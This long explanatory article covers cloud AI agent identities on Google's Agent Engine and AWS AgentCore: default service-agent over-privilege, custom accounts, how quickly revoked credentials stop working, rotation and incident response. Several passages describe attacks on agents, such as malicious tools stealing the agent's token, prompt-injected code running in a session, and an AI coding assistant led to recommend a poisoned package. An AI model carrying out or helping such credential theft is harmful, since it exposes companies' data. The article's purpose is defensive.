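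The disagreement over Agent Engine is about whether a person who may change an agent's code should also get the agent's access to data. Google's answer has some logic, because code has to run under some identity, and whoever controls the code can use that identity. But Google applies a stricter rule when customers use their own service accounts. Google Cloud's set-up instructions require a developer who deploys an agent under such an account to first have a role that permits its use, but list no equivalent step for the default identity. In XM Cyber's test, permission to update the agent was enough to use the default identity, even though that identity could read files that the attacker could not.

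In its 2024 "ModeLeak" research, Unit 42 reported two vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, both of which Google fixed. The first involved custom jobs, which let customers run their own code on the platform. By misusing the permissions for these jobs, the researchers gained access to all the data services in a project. The second could have let an attacker copy a company's models. The first closely resembles XM Cyber's findings, since in each case a limited permission on the AI platform gave access to data elsewhere in the project.

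Google also accepted a separate report from Unit 42 about a flaw in the software library that developers use to work with Vertex AI, and completed the fix in a version released on 15 April 2026. So Google fixed security problems in Vertex AI that it regarded as defects, but it told XM Cyber that the default access was part of the design.

Unit 42's research on the default identity led to more changes than XM Cyber's had. Google changed the ADK's deployment process, and Unit 42 noted that its demonstration code might no longer work as a result. Unit 42 did not say what Google had changed, or whether an agent's code could still obtain the token. Google's mid-2025 set-up page described only deployment through a staging bucket, while the late-2026 page also describes uploading source files directly. Direct upload may not be the change Unit 42 meant, and it would not by itself stop a malicious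 tool from contacting the metadata service.

Google also revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. This made the default identity easier to notice, although the set-up page of mid-2025 had already named the service agent and pointed readers to the full list of its permissions. Unit 42 remarked that the security implications of documented behaviour are not always obvious.

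Google mainly advised customers to "bring your own service account" (BYOSA), which means running the agent under a service account that the customer creates and grants permissions to. SecurityWeek reported that Google had addressed the issue by revising its documentation. But neither the new documentation nor the advice reduced the access of agents already running under the default identity, and Unit 42 did not report that Google had narrowed that identity's permissions. By late 2026 Google Cloud was recommending a separate identity for each agent, but agents still ran under the Reasoning Engine Service Agent unless the customer chose another identity.

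## April 2026: replacing the default identity with one the customer owns

Google advised customers to run their agents under a service account they own. This lets the customer decide what the token can access, although it does not make the token harder to steal. By April 2026, Google Cloud's set-up page listed two alternatives to the default service agent: a custom service account, and a separate identity for each agent, which was still in preview.

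### Setting up the account

The instructions that Google Cloud gave in August 2026 were in substance the same as in April. They come down to five steps:

1. Create a service account.
2. Grant it the Agent Platform User role (called Vertex AI User in April), which the account "likely needs" to run an agent.
3. Grant it any further roles that the agent's code requires, such as permission to read stored files.
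4. Give the developer who will deploy the agent the Service Account User role on the new account.
5. Name the account, by its email address, when deploying the agent.

The metadata service then gives the agent's code tokens for the custom account. The code usually doesn't need to change, because Google's software libraries use whatever identity the environment provides.

The Service Account User role includes the iam.serviceAccounts.actAs permission, which lets someone attach the account to software they deploy. If this permission weren't required, anyone who could deploy an agent could run it under the most powerful account in the project. Google instructs customers to grant the role on the new account only. A developer who holds it on the whole project can deploy under every service account there.

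A new service account cannot read the project's files until the customer grants it a role that allows this, either on a single bucket or on the whole project. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* directs readers to add roles on the project's access page, where a new role covers the whole project. A developer who adds permission to read stored files this way lets the custom account read every bucket in the project, as the default identity already could. To limit the agent to one bucket, the developer has to grant the role on that bucket.

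The Agent Platform User role may also allow more than an agent needs. Google Cloud tells developers to get the same role on their project to use Agent Runtime, which suggests that the role lets its holder create and update agents. If so, a thief with the custom account's token could deploy a new agent under the default identity and use it to read the rest of the project's files. Neither XM Cyber nor Unit 42 reported testing this attack, but a customer can prevent it with a narrower role. Google Cloud gives an example of a custom role that lets a service account send requests to a model but not manage the endpoint that serves it. A role for an agent could similarly let it call models but not change agents.

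### Using an account from another project

Some companies keep their service accounts in one project, where a central team manages them, and run their agents in others. This takes extra configuration. The project with the accounts must not enforce an organization policy that stops other projects from using them. The custom account needs its roles in the project where the agent runs. The company must also give the Service Account Token Creator role to that project's Agent Platform Service Agent. This is a different service agent from the default identity.

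The Token Creator role lets its holder create access tokens for a service account. Google's service presumably needs the role to obtain tokens for an account outside the agent's project, but the role also lets the service agent, an identity managed by Google, act as the custom account. The agent's code does not run as the service agent, so a thief who steals the agent's token does not gain the right to create tokens. Someone who obtained the service agent's own credentials could create new tokens for the custom account for as long as those credentials worked.

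How many accounts this exposes depends on where the customer grants the role. The set-up page tells customers to grant it "in the project where the service account is located", which they could take to mean on the whole project. If they do, the service agent can create tokens for every account in that project, which might be most of the company's accounts if the project is a central one. In a separate guide to training and serving models, Google Cloud grants the same role on the single custom account, which is safer.

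That guide also shows why an agent should not share its account with other software. If the account will also be used to serve a model's predictions, the customer must give the service agent the Service Account Admin role on it, which lets the service agent change who may use the account.

### What one stolen token reads

Suppose a project has 40 storage buckets and three agents. One agent answers customers' questions about their orders, one drafts invoices and one summarizes support tickets. Each needs to read one bucket, and no two need the same one. An attacker steals a token from one of them. The number of buckets the attacker can then read depends on how the company has set up the agents' identities:

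| Identity | Accounts to create | Buckets that one stolen token can read |
|---|---|---|
| Default service agent | 0 | 40 |
| One custom account shared by the three agents | 1 | 3 |
| One custom account per agent | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows are for a company that grants access bucket by bucket. If it instead gives a custom account a storage role on the whole project, the number returns to 40.

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the default identity. A shared account puts 37 buckets out of the thief's reach, and separate accounts protect only two more. Those two, which hold the invoices and the support tickets, can still be important. The order agent is probably the easiest to attack because it talks to the public, and under a shared account its token also gives access to both.

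The difference grows with the number of agents. If *n* agents each need a different bucket, a token from a shared account gives access to all *n* buckets, while a token from a separate account still gives access to only one. With 20 agents, a token from the shared account would give access to half the project's storage.

Besides access to buckets, agents often need keys for outside services, which customers can keep in Secret Manager, Google's store for passwords and keys. Google Cloud notes that these secrets belong to the project and that several agents can share them. If the order agent's account can read every secret in the project, a thief could copy keys that still work long after the access token expires. The company should therefore also grant the account access to individual secrets rather than to all of them.

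### What a custom account leaves open

Unit 42 described BYOSA as "effectively mitigating the risk of excessive privileges". This is true if the customer grants the account few privileges, but BYOSA does not address token theft. A custom account's token is normally still a bearer token, so a thief can use it on another machine. Companies can restrict this separately with VPC Service Controls, a Google feature that sets a boundary around a company's cloud services. According to Google Cloud, it blocks a deployed agent's access to the public internet and confines data movement to networks the company has authorized.

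Running agents keep their old identity until someone updates or redeploys them with the new account. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes an effective identity field that shows which service agent or service account each deployed agent runs under. A company can check this field to find agents that still use the old identity.

The default service agent stays in the project even after every agent has moved, because Google still uses it to import container images that customers supply. If a developer deploys another agent and forgets to name an account, that agent runs under the default identity, and its token can again read all 40 buckets. The company could remove the service agent's role on the project's access page, but features that depend on the role might then fail.

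Some of the platform's other features do not use a custom account even if the customer has configured one. For example, Google Cloud says that its own service agent still reads the stored data for batch inference, in which a model processes a stored collection of inputs.

Accounts also tend to gain permissions. When an agent fails because it lacks access, the developer can fix the error by adding a role. If the agent later stops needing the role, nothing fails, so nobody has an immediate reason to remove it. After a year the order agent's account might be able to read ten buckets instead of one, and anyone who stole its token could use every role the company had forgotten to remove.

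A company can also set a principal access boundary, a policy that restricts which resources an identity can access, whatever its roles allow. In an example from Google Cloud, the policy confines identities to one folder, which is a group of projects. That would block access someone had granted by mistake in a project outside the folder, but it would not keep the order agent out of the other 39 buckets in its own project.

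Anyone who can deploy an agent under an account can use that account's permissions. Suppose a developer cannot open the invoice bucket but has the Service Account User role on the invoice agent's account. The developer can deploy a new agent under that account with code that reads and prints the invoices. This is similar to XM Cyber's attack on Agent Engine.

BYOSA still improves on the default identity here, because the company can decide separately for each account who may deploy agents under it. But Google's set-up instructions require the role for deploying an agent and do not mention updates to an agent that already runs under the account, and XM Cyber's attack used an update. A company relying on this protection should therefore test whether Google rejects an update from a developer who lacks the role.

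### The same choices on Amazon's platform

AgentCore runs each agent under an execution role in the customer's own AWS account, so Amazon's customers already own the identities that their agents use. But AWS's starter toolkit gave those identities broad permissions by default. The closest AWS equivalent to a well-configured custom account on Google's platform is a separate execution role for each agent, limited to what that agent needs. A role that can use only one named bucket, as in AWS's example, would give the same result as the last row of the table.

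The AWS permission iam:PassRole corresponds to Google's iam.serviceAccounts.actAs. A developer needs it for any role they assign to a new agent or interpreter. Administrators can limit which roles it covers and which AWS services may receive them. Without such limits, a developer could give a new interpreter a powerful role, as Sood had warned.

Limiting the permission by service is not enough on AgentCore, because agent runtimes, gateways and interpreters count as the same AWS service. Administrators need to keep a short list of the individual roles each developer may pass.

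AWS checks iam:PassRole when someone assigns a role, but not when someone later uses the agent or tool that has the role. Even a strict limit on iam:PassRole would not have stopped Sood from sending code directly to an existing interpreter. To prevent that, a company has to restrict who may invoke the interpreter or give its role so few permissions that an attacker would gain little by using it.

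If the interpreter has no role, the order agent can read a file with its own role and pass the contents on for analysis. Malicious code in the interpreter could then read that file but nothing else in the 40 buckets. A browser that only opens web pages can also do without a role. This is less convenient when an interpreter has to process many large files, since the agent must fetch and pass on each one. Attackers can also still target the agent's own role.

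The fixed functions that Sood recommended for interpreters can also reduce what the agent's role can access. If a function returned the status of one order, the order agent's role could let it call that function but not read the bucket. A thief with the role's credentials could then look up orders one at a time, but not list the files or copy them all at once.

The function still has access to the bucket, so it would be a confused deputy if it returned any file a caller named. The developer has to restrict what callers can request, and should ideally check that the order belongs to the customer asking. Writing such functions takes more effort than granting a role, and they suit agents with predictable tasks better than agents that have to explore data freely.

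### Whether the work is worth it

Giving each of the three agents in the example its own account requires three new accounts, three bucket permissions and a decision about who may deploy under each account. This is little work, and it cuts each agent's access from 40 buckets to one. The task is harder for a company with hundreds of agents, which must also track which accounts are still in use and which roles they still need. Google Cloud recommends managing access programmatically with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from written configuration files. Colleagues can then review a new permission as they would a change to the agent's code.

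Large companies may also run into a limit on custom service accounts. In its guide for models, Google Cloud allows at most 20 per project, region and service. The guide does not cover agents specifically, but if the limit applies to them too, a company with 30 agents in one region would have to let some share an account or spread them over several projects.

Using separate projects can help in any case, because the default service agent's storage access covers only its own project. A company could run the three agents in a new project, leave the 40 buckets where they are, and give the new project's default service agent access to three of them. A stolen token would then open the same three buckets as a token from a shared custom account, plus anything stored in the new project. The company would not have to create any accounts, but the agents would still share one identity.

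The option that Google recommends, Agent Identity, avoids most of the account management. Google creates an identity for each agent, and Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced that the feature was generally available for Agent Runtime. According to Google Cloud, such an agent can at first call models, write logs, and use only its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. This is a safer starting point than the Agent Platform User role if that role really does allow changes to other agents. Google Cloud suggests giving common permissions to all agents in a project at once and granting access to data agent by agent. In the example, each agent would again be able to read one bucket. (Google also binds these agents' tokens to the environment they run in, which a custom service account does not do by itself.)

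But customers still have to choose one of these options, because the default was the same in August 2026 as in April. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce no change to it in their entries for 6 to 23 November. Unit 42 gave no figure for how many customers had switched to BYOSA, so its research does not show how much the advice has reduced the number of exposed agents.

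## December 2025 to May 2026: how quickly a revoked credential stops working

A service account with few permissions limits what a thief can read with a stolen token, but not for how long. A company that notices the theft may need to end the thief's access before the token expires. How fast it can do so depends on the type of credential and on how long the change takes to reach all the provider's servers. Researchers who timed this between December 2025 and May 2026 got results ranging from four seconds to almost 23 minutes.

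### What happens to tokens already issued

Google Cloud says that access tokens for service accounts "can't be revoked" before they expire. They last one hour by default, and customers can extend that to as much as 12 hours. Google's command line tool has a revoke command that cancels the token for an employee's account on Google's servers. For a service account, the command only removes the credential from the user's own machine and prints a warning, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud auth revoke*.

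Deleting a service account key does not solve the problem either. A thief who has the key file can no longer use it to request access tokens, but tokens already issued keep working. An agent on Agent Engine usually has no key file anyway, because it gets its tokens from the metadata service.

The company therefore has to act on the account that the token belongs to. If it disables the account, Google rejects the account's existing tokens and refuses to issue new ones. According to Google Cloud, any unexpired token, including a stolen one, works again once someone re-enables the account. In its response guide, Google therefore tells customers to wait at least 60 minutes before re-enabling the account, or longer if they have extended the lifetime of their tokens. Deleting the account also blocks its tokens, but Google recommends disabling it first and watching for at least 24 hours to see what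 breaks.

A company can also keep the account and take away its permissions. The stolen token remains genuine, but the storage service returns an error because the account may no longer read the file. The company can do this with a deny policy, which lists permissions that certain identities may not use, whatever roles they have. Google checks deny policies before policies that grant access. A deny policy lets investigators block sensitive operations without shutting down the whole account. But Google Cloud's *Deny policies* notes that customers can deny only some permissions, so a company should check in advance that it can deny the ones its agents use.

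AWS's temporary credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, and according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials* they "cannot be revoked" once issued. But AWS checks their permissions at every request, so a company can make them useless by changing what the role they belong to may do. The safest change is a policy that explicitly denies the role everything. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that removing the role's own permissions may not be enough, because a storage bucket can have a separate policy that gives the role access. An explicit denial overrides the bucket's policy.

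Denying everything also stops the legitimate agent. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a narrower measure, in which an administrator revokes only a role's active sessions. A session is one period of use of a role, with its own temporary credentials. AWS attaches a policy to the role that denies every request from sessions that started before the revocation. The policy also covers sessions that start in roughly the next 30 seconds, in case someone obtains new credentials before the policy takes effect everywhere. Sessions that start later work normally.

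This suits an employee who has accidentally exposed a credential and can sign in again. It is less suitable for a hijacked agent, because if the attacker's code is still running in the agent's environment, it can read the new credentials as easily as it read the old ones.

### When Google manages the stolen identity

Customers can disable or delete the service accounts they create, but Google Cloud gives them no direct access to service agents. A company whose agent ran under the default identity therefore has no account of its own to disable.

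It can still take away the service agent's permissions in its own project. An administrator can remove the Reasoning Engine Service Agent's role on the project or add a deny policy. Google Cloud lets a deny rule name all the service agents in a project at once, but this could disrupt other Google services that work through them, so Google recommends exempting service agents from broad deny rules. Because a service agent is technically a service account, a rule can presumably name the Reasoning Engine Service Agent alone, which would do less damage.

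Even then, every agent that shares the default identity loses its access. The company also cannot control permissions the service agent holds elsewhere. The token in Unit 42's research gave access to private repositories belonging to Google, and only Google could have revoked that access.

Besides their narrower permissions, this is another reason to run agents under custom accounts. A company can disable a custom account at any time, and if each agent has its own, the other agents keep working.

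### Why a change takes time

Large cloud providers keep copies of their access rules on many servers, so requests get a quick answer wherever they arrive and the service keeps running if some machines fail. But a change reaches some copies before others. Engineers call this eventual consistency, because the copies may differ for a while but will all match in the end.

A revoked credential can still work after one request has been refused, because servers may receive the change at different times. Suppose a company disables a service account at noon. Two seconds later, a thief's request reaches a server that has the change and fails. A second after that, the thief's next request reaches a server that still has the old rules and succeeds. The revocation window is the time between ordering a revocation and the last request that succeeds, so anyone measuring it has to keep sending requests for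 some time after the first refusal.

Both providers tell customers about the delay. AWS warns that policy updates may take a few minutes. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* estimates that a change to an allow or deny policy typically takes two minutes, but potentially seven minutes or longer. If an account gets its access through a Google group, removing it from the group typically takes several minutes to take effect, and potentially hours. Google adds that removals generally spread more slowly than additions. In an emergency, a company that has given its agents access through groups should therefore use a deny policy or disable the account.

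### Four seconds on AWS

Researchers measured a much shorter delay on AWS. In December 2025, Eduard Agavriloae of the security company OFFENSAI reported that AWS takes about four seconds to enforce a change to an identity's access. Agavriloae's *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency* lists many changes with this delay, including new denial policies, revoked sessions and deleted access keys (AWS's long-lived keys).

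A four-second delay hardly matters if the thief can only read files from one bucket, since it allows a few more downloads at most. It matters much more if the stolen identity has administrative rights. AWS shows a change in its settings before enforcing it, so an intruder who can edit permissions may notice a restriction and undo it before it takes effect. A program can easily react in time, though a person would struggle to. The defender may then believe the credential is harmless when it still works.

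AWS no longer lets an intruder use a deleted access key to create a new one, but Agavriloae reported that the other delays remained exploitable.

Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* tested how well the usual countermeasures work against such an intruder. It used an open-source tool that OFFENSAI had built to simulate the intruder so that companies could practise their response. Sonrai's tester gave the tool full administrator permissions and then tried nearly a dozen ways of taking them back. The tester deleted and rewrote the identity's permissions, attached AWS's ready-made denial policies, deactivated access keys, deleted the role and ran AWS's automated containment procedure. The tool kept or regained its access each time. Revoking the role's sessions also failed, because AWS does this by attaching a policy that an administrator can remove.

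Service control policies, which apply to a whole organization, did work. An administrator of a single AWS account cannot remove them, so the intruder could see the restriction but not undo it. Sonrai's own commercial product, which relies on these policies, also worked. Fast scripts stopped the tool in some attempts, but Sonrai cautioned that they depended on this tool's timing and might fail against another.

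The test was a bad case, because the tool started with every permission and its author improved it over several rounds using the tester's feedback. Sonrai described attackers' use of the technique as still to come. An agent that answers questions about orders has no reason to edit permissions, and if its role doesn't allow it to, an ordinary denial policy will stay in force. The tests are relevant mainly to companies that have given an agent an administrator's role for convenience.

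Agavriloae recommends first applying a service control policy that denies the stolen identity every action, and only then doing the ordinary clean-up, such as deleting keys and revoking sessions. He describes the block as immediate. Even if the policy takes some time to spread, this order makes sense because the intruder cannot remove it in the meantime.

Service control policies cover only accounts that belong to an AWS organization, and they do not apply to identities in the organization's management account. A policy that names one identity does not restrict any others the intruder has already created, so the clean-up has to include a search for those.

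Other cloud providers have this problem too. Kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers* describes a small independent test that found revocation delays of about four seconds on AWS, five on Google Cloud, seven on Alibaba Cloud and 14 on Microsoft's Azure. On Google Cloud, the tester disabled a service account that had the powerful Owner role, and the account was still able to re-enable itself. Azure did better in one respect, because it kept rejecting the user's old token for a time after the account was reactivated. Kabinet warns that the timings are rough because network delays affect them.

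Google's closest equivalent to a service control policy is probably a deny policy attached to the whole organization. It applies to every project in the organization, and an account that administers only one project should not be able to remove it. Kabinet did not test this defence.

### Up to 23 minutes for a deleted Google API key

In May 2026, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, by Leon at the security company Aikido, reported a much longer delay for API keys. Programs use these keys to call services such as Google Maps and Gemini, Google's family of AI models. An API key is long-lived and is a different credential from the access token that an agent gets from the metadata service, but an agent may well have an API key among its stored secrets. If the key's project has Gemini enabled, a thief can use the key to read the customer's uploaded files and cached conversations.

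Leon ran ten trials over two days from a home internet connection on the US East Coast. In each trial, he created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. He sent a steady stream of requests to try to reach as many of Google's servers as possible. He repeated some of the measurements a few weeks later to rule out a temporary network problem.

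Deleted keys kept working for between nearly eight and nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Keys for Maps and the database service BigQuery behaved the same way, which suggests that the delay depends on the type of key rather than the service it opens.

Ten trials are enough to show that the delay lasts for minutes, but not to establish its maximum. Leon points out that an attacker has no reason to limit the request rate as he did, and that he could not tell whether a higher rate would have lengthened the delay.

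He then repeated the experiment from rented machines in three Google regions, sending requests from all three at the same time after each of five deletions. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% from the eastern United States and from western Europe, but 22% from South-East Asia. In the first minute of one trial, the rates were 82%, 60% and 32%. Leon had expected the key to work for longer in distant regions. He could not explain the result from outside Google, because a machine's location does not show which of Google's servers checks its requests.

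Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner. A newer type of Gemini key took about a minute, and a service account key about five seconds. The five-second figure does not cover access tokens that a thief has already obtained with the key.

### The dispute over "won't fix"

Google closed Leon's report as "won't fix". Leon understood Google to consider the delay a known property of the system and not a security issue.

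A reasonable argument for this view is that making every server check one central record before accepting a key would slow requests, and a failure of that record could stop them all. Customers accept short delays in many other cloud settings for the same reason. Leon himself acknowledges that systems of this size are hard to build.

But he argues that long delays are unacceptable when a customer is trying to shut out a thief, and that Google's other credentials show that faster revocation is possible. The delay also affects companies that create a key for one task and then delete it, because the key may keep working for more than 20 minutes. Customers cannot speed up the revocation or find out when it has finished. He also objects to the wording of Google's deletion dialog: "Once deleted, it can no longer be used to make API requests."

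The comparison with other credentials is strong evidence that Google can revoke keys quickly at scale. It does not show how much work changing the older keys would take, since customers already use them in many programs. The complaint about the dialog does not depend on this, because Google could correct the text without changing its servers.

In late November 2026, Google Cloud's guide to stolen credentials still did not mention any delay after an API key is deleted. It told customers how long to wait for a service account's tokens to expire, but its instructions for API keys ended with deleting the old key. Leon advises customers to assume that deletion takes 30 minutes and to watch the key's usage during that time.

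### How much a thief can do in the window

Suppose a thief sends four requests a second with a deleted API key, and the window lasts 16 minutes, the median in the first experiment. That is 4 × 60 × 16 = 3,840 requests. If Google's servers accept 49% of them, as they did for requests from the eastern United States, and each accepted request downloads one file, the thief gets about 1,900 files after the company believes it has cut off access.

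The same rate gives very different totals for other credentials:

| What the company does | How long the thief can continue | Requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a Google API key (thief in the eastern US) | 16 minutes, with 49% accepted | About 1,900 |
| Deletes a Google API key (thief in South-East Asia) | 16 minutes, with 22% accepted | About 840 |
| Deletes a newer Gemini key | 1 minute | At most 240 |
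| Disables a Google service account | 5 seconds | At most 20 |
| Denies everything to an AWS role that cannot edit permissions | 4 seconds | At most 16 |
| Deletes a service account key but leaves the account enabled | Up to 60 minutes, using a token already issued | Up to 14,400 |

The figures combine separate experiments and are only illustrations. The largest total comes from deleting the key without also revoking the token, and faster propagation between servers would not prevent that. For an agent's identity, choosing the right kind of revocation therefore matters more than the few seconds the change takes to spread.

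### Shutting off a stolen agent identity

The providers' guidance and Agavriloae's recommendation can be combined into one sequence for an agent whose credentials someone has stolen:

1. Block the identity. On AWS, apply a service control policy that denies everything to the agent's role. On Google Cloud, disable the agent's custom service account. If that account could re-enable itself, attach a deny policy to the organization first. If the agent used the default identity, remove the service agent's role or deny its permissions.
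2. Stop the agent, so that it cannot hand out a fresh token.
3. Find out how the attacker got in, and remove the malicious tool or fix the flaw.
4. Clean up. Delete stolen keys, revoke older sessions, and look for keys and accounts that the intruder created. Replace any secrets the agent could read.
5. Restart the agent under a new identity, or wait until the stolen token has expired before re-enabling the old one.

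Blocking the identity comes first because stopping the agent does not invalidate a token that the thief has already copied. Google Cloud gives the same warning about developers' computers. The company still has to stop the agent before it lifts the block, or the attacker's code could collect a new token as soon as the identity worked again.

In the last step, the company can create a second service account with the same narrow permissions, deploy the repaired agent under it and leave the old account permanently disabled. The stolen token then never works again, and customers don't have to wait an hour for the service to return.

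Some of this requires preparation. On Google Cloud, applying a deny policy requires the Deny Admin role on the organization, which a developer who looks after one agent is unlikely to have. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets*, which covers employees' stolen sign-ins, assumes that the company already has a deny-all service control policy in place and recommends automating the steps. The same preparation would help with agents, because finding the right administrator and writing a policy during an attack would take far longer than four seconds.

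Cutting off an identity also cuts off everyone who uses it legitimately. Google warns that any workload using a disabled account loses access immediately, and AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work when an administrator revokes a role's sessions. How much stops working depends heavily on how the company set up its identities. In the earlier example of three agents, disabling the order agent's own account stops only the answers about orders. If the three agents share an account, disabling it also stops invoice drafting and support ticket summaries. If they use the default identity, cutting it off stops all three agents, and other features that depend on the service agent may fail.

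This can make a company hesitate when it only suspects a theft. But if the company disables an account and the alarm turns out to be false, it can re-enable the account without waiting. AWS's automated containment procedure can show its planned changes before making them, and it is designed to save the identity's original settings so that a company can try to restore them afterwards.

Google's deny policies allow a less disruptive response. While investigators work, a company could block the order agent from reading stored files but let it keep answering general questions. This would help little if the agent needs the order files for nearly every answer, in which case the company might as well disable its account.

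## 2026: what rotation and short lifetimes limit

A company can block a stolen identity only after noticing the theft. Short lifetimes and scheduled rotation also limit thefts that nobody notices, because the stolen credential stops working at a set time. How much they help depends on how quickly the company detects thefts and whether the thief can also get the replacement credential.

### Replacing a credential in the right order

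Companies rotate credentials on a schedule, for example every 90 days, or because someone has stolen one. Suppose the order agent uses a long-lived key for a delivery company's tracking service. In a scheduled rotation, the company can avoid an outage by working in this order:

1. Issue a second key and leave the first one active.
2. Give the agent the new key.
3. Confirm that the agent is using the new key and that nothing else still uses the old one.
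4. Disable the old key, wait to see whether anything breaks, and then delete it.

The third step is easy to get wrong, because a forgotten program, such as one that produces a monthly report, may depend on the same key. Google counts each service account key's authentications, which shows whether the old key is still in use. Amazon's rented servers follow much the same order automatically. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new credentials are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

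After a theft, disabling the old key last has a serious drawback because the thief can use it until then. If the key gives access to customers' data, the company should disable it first and accept the outage. If it only shows where parcels are, keeping the agent running for another hour may be worth the risk. A company that rotates its keys regularly has an advantage because it already knows which programs will fail without the old key.

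### How long a stolen credential stays useful

If a thief is equally likely to steal a credential at any moment in its lifetime, it on average stays valid for half that lifetime after the theft. That is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

The company can end the thief's access sooner by noticing the theft and revoking the credential. If noticing takes a time *D* and revocation takes *R*, then:

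exposure = the smaller of (remaining life) and (*D* + *R*)

Suppose detection takes six hours and revocation takes a few seconds, as it does for a Google service account or an ordinary AWS role. A 90-day key almost always has more than six hours left, so the thief can use it for about six hours. A one-hour token expires before anyone notices the theft, after 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. The shorter lifetime reduces average exposure by a factor of about 12.

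In other cases, the average exposure depends on the lifetime *L* and on *T* = *D* + *R*. If *T* is shorter than *L*, the theft has a probability of *T*/*L* of happening in the last stretch *T* of the lifetime, and the credential then expires after *T*/2 on average. If the theft happens earlier, the thief has the full time *T*. The average exposure is therefore *T* − *T*²/(2*L*). If *T* is longer than *L*, the average is *L*/2.

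| Time to detect and revoke | 90-day key | 12-hour token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 4.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 30 days | 25 days | 6 hours | 30 minutes |
| Never | 45 days | 6 hours | 30 minutes |

Short lifetimes help most when detection is slow. A company that reliably caught thefts within ten minutes would gain almost nothing from them.

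The figures apply to a theft at a random moment. An attacker whose code is running inside the agent's environment can wait for a fresh token and use it for nearly the full hour. Even 30 minutes may be enough to copy every file in the order agent's bucket.

### Lifetimes on the two platforms

On Agent Engine, service account tokens last one hour by default, which is also the maximum unless the customer changes an organization policy. Software can request a shorter lifetime from Google Cloud, down to five minutes. Tokens for Google's newer agent identities also last an hour by default, or less if the certificate a token is bound to is about to expire.

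AWS is less specific about AgentCore. Its page on credentials management calls the credentials temporary but gives no lifetime. For Runtime Instances, an option for running agents on rented servers, AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* adds only that AgentCore refreshes the credentials "periodically". A guide by Inventive HQ gives one hour as the default when software takes on an AWS role, but AgentCore may use a different setting. Every temporary AWS credential carries an expiry time, so a company can check the lifetime on a credential its own agent has received.

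### Old keys that outlived a ban

Some long-lived keys have no expiry date, so a thief can use them until someone notices. Many companies have therefore banned new service account keys, and Google applies such a ban by default to organizations created since 3 May 2024. But the ban does not affect existing keys.

*From a Leaked Pipeline Credential to Bulk Data* (Stevens, 2026) illustrates the problem with a composite company. Its early data team left a key file on a shared drive, and a former contractor's laptop backup contained another copy. The company later banned new keys, but anyone with the old file could still read its data. Stevens confirmed this in a test project in October 2026. With the ban in force, Google refused to create a new key, but a key made during a short, approved exception to the ban still obtained new access tokens. Google's setting for a maximum key lifetime likewise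 applies only to keys created after the customer turns it on.

The example is about a data processing job, not an AI agent, and an agent on Agent Engine normally needs no key file. But a company that moves an agent off the default identity may reuse an existing service account. If that account has an old key, anyone who finds that key can use all the agent's permissions without attacking the agent. Creating a new account for each agent avoids this. Google Cloud does not let developers create long-lived keys for agent identities.

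To find surviving keys, Stevens recommends listing all the keys the company manages, picking out those without an expiry date and checking when each last authenticated. Anyone testing whether an old key still works should make sure the software requests a new token, because Google's command line tool can return a saved one whether or not the key is valid.

### When the intruder is still inside

The exposure formula assumes that the thief has a copy of one credential. An intruder who still has code in the agent's environment can keep fetching new ones, so exposure lasts until the company has removed that code and the last token the intruder copied has expired. If the code stays for ten days, cutting the token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes shortens the exposure by less than an hour. The overlap that keeps legitimate software running during an AWS rotation also lets the intruder continue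 without interruption.

Limiting session length can help. By default, AgentCore ends a session after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total, and AWS lets customers reduce either limit to one minute. Code that an attacker got into a single session through prompt injection disappears with the session's microVM, so the attacker has to start again. But malicious code in one of the agent's own tools runs again in the next session.

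Correcting the agent's code is not enough to remove an intruder. AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* explains that a running session keeps the code it started with, even after the customer has updated the agent. The company therefore has to stop the old sessions as well. (The same page shows that AWS has tightened its rules on the metadata service since February. From 30 June 2026 it has rejected calls to any agent whose settings do not require a session token, however old the agent is.)

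Runtime Instances give an intruder more time than microVMs. InfoQ (2026) reported that their sessions can last fourteen days, compared with eight hours for microVMs. Several agents can share a Runtime Instances server, and AWS warns that any code on it can read every agent's credentials. After a theft, the company should treat all agents' credentials on that server as stolen.

Some thieves can keep getting new access tokens without staying inside the agent. An agent that acts for a user may hold a refresh token, which software exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to sign in again. Google ties each refresh token to the application it was issued to, so a thief also needs that application's credentials. An attacker inside the agent may find both in the same place. A refresh token can be cancelled directly, unlike a service account's access token.

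### Secrets the agent could read

Suppose the order agent's role can read a store of 12 passwords and keys for outside services. A thief with the role's token can copy all 12 in a few seconds. These are second-order secrets, meaning credentials that a thief obtains by using another credential. The token expires within the hour, but the payment and delivery companies will accept their keys until someone replaces them, and the thief keeps some access until all 12 credentials have stopped working.

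The company therefore has to rotate everything the stolen role could read, unless it has reliable evidence of what the thief read. If one of the 12 secrets opens a second store, the secrets in that store need rotating too.

The company should block the stolen identity before it puts new secrets in the store, or the thief can read the replacements. It also has to cancel each old key with the service that issued it. Overwriting the stored copy changes what the agent uses but does not stop the payment company from accepting the old key.

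Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes an attack that probably left a software provider with a long list of credentials to replace. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated the attack, in which an AI coding assistant on a developer's computer recommended a software package that the attacker had poisoned. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's code repositories and stole the secrets in them. If each repository held only three secrets, the company had about 300 to replace.

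In another operation, reported in iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, researchers found stolen credentials for cloud services, payment platforms, databases and messaging systems. Keys for AI providers were the largest category.

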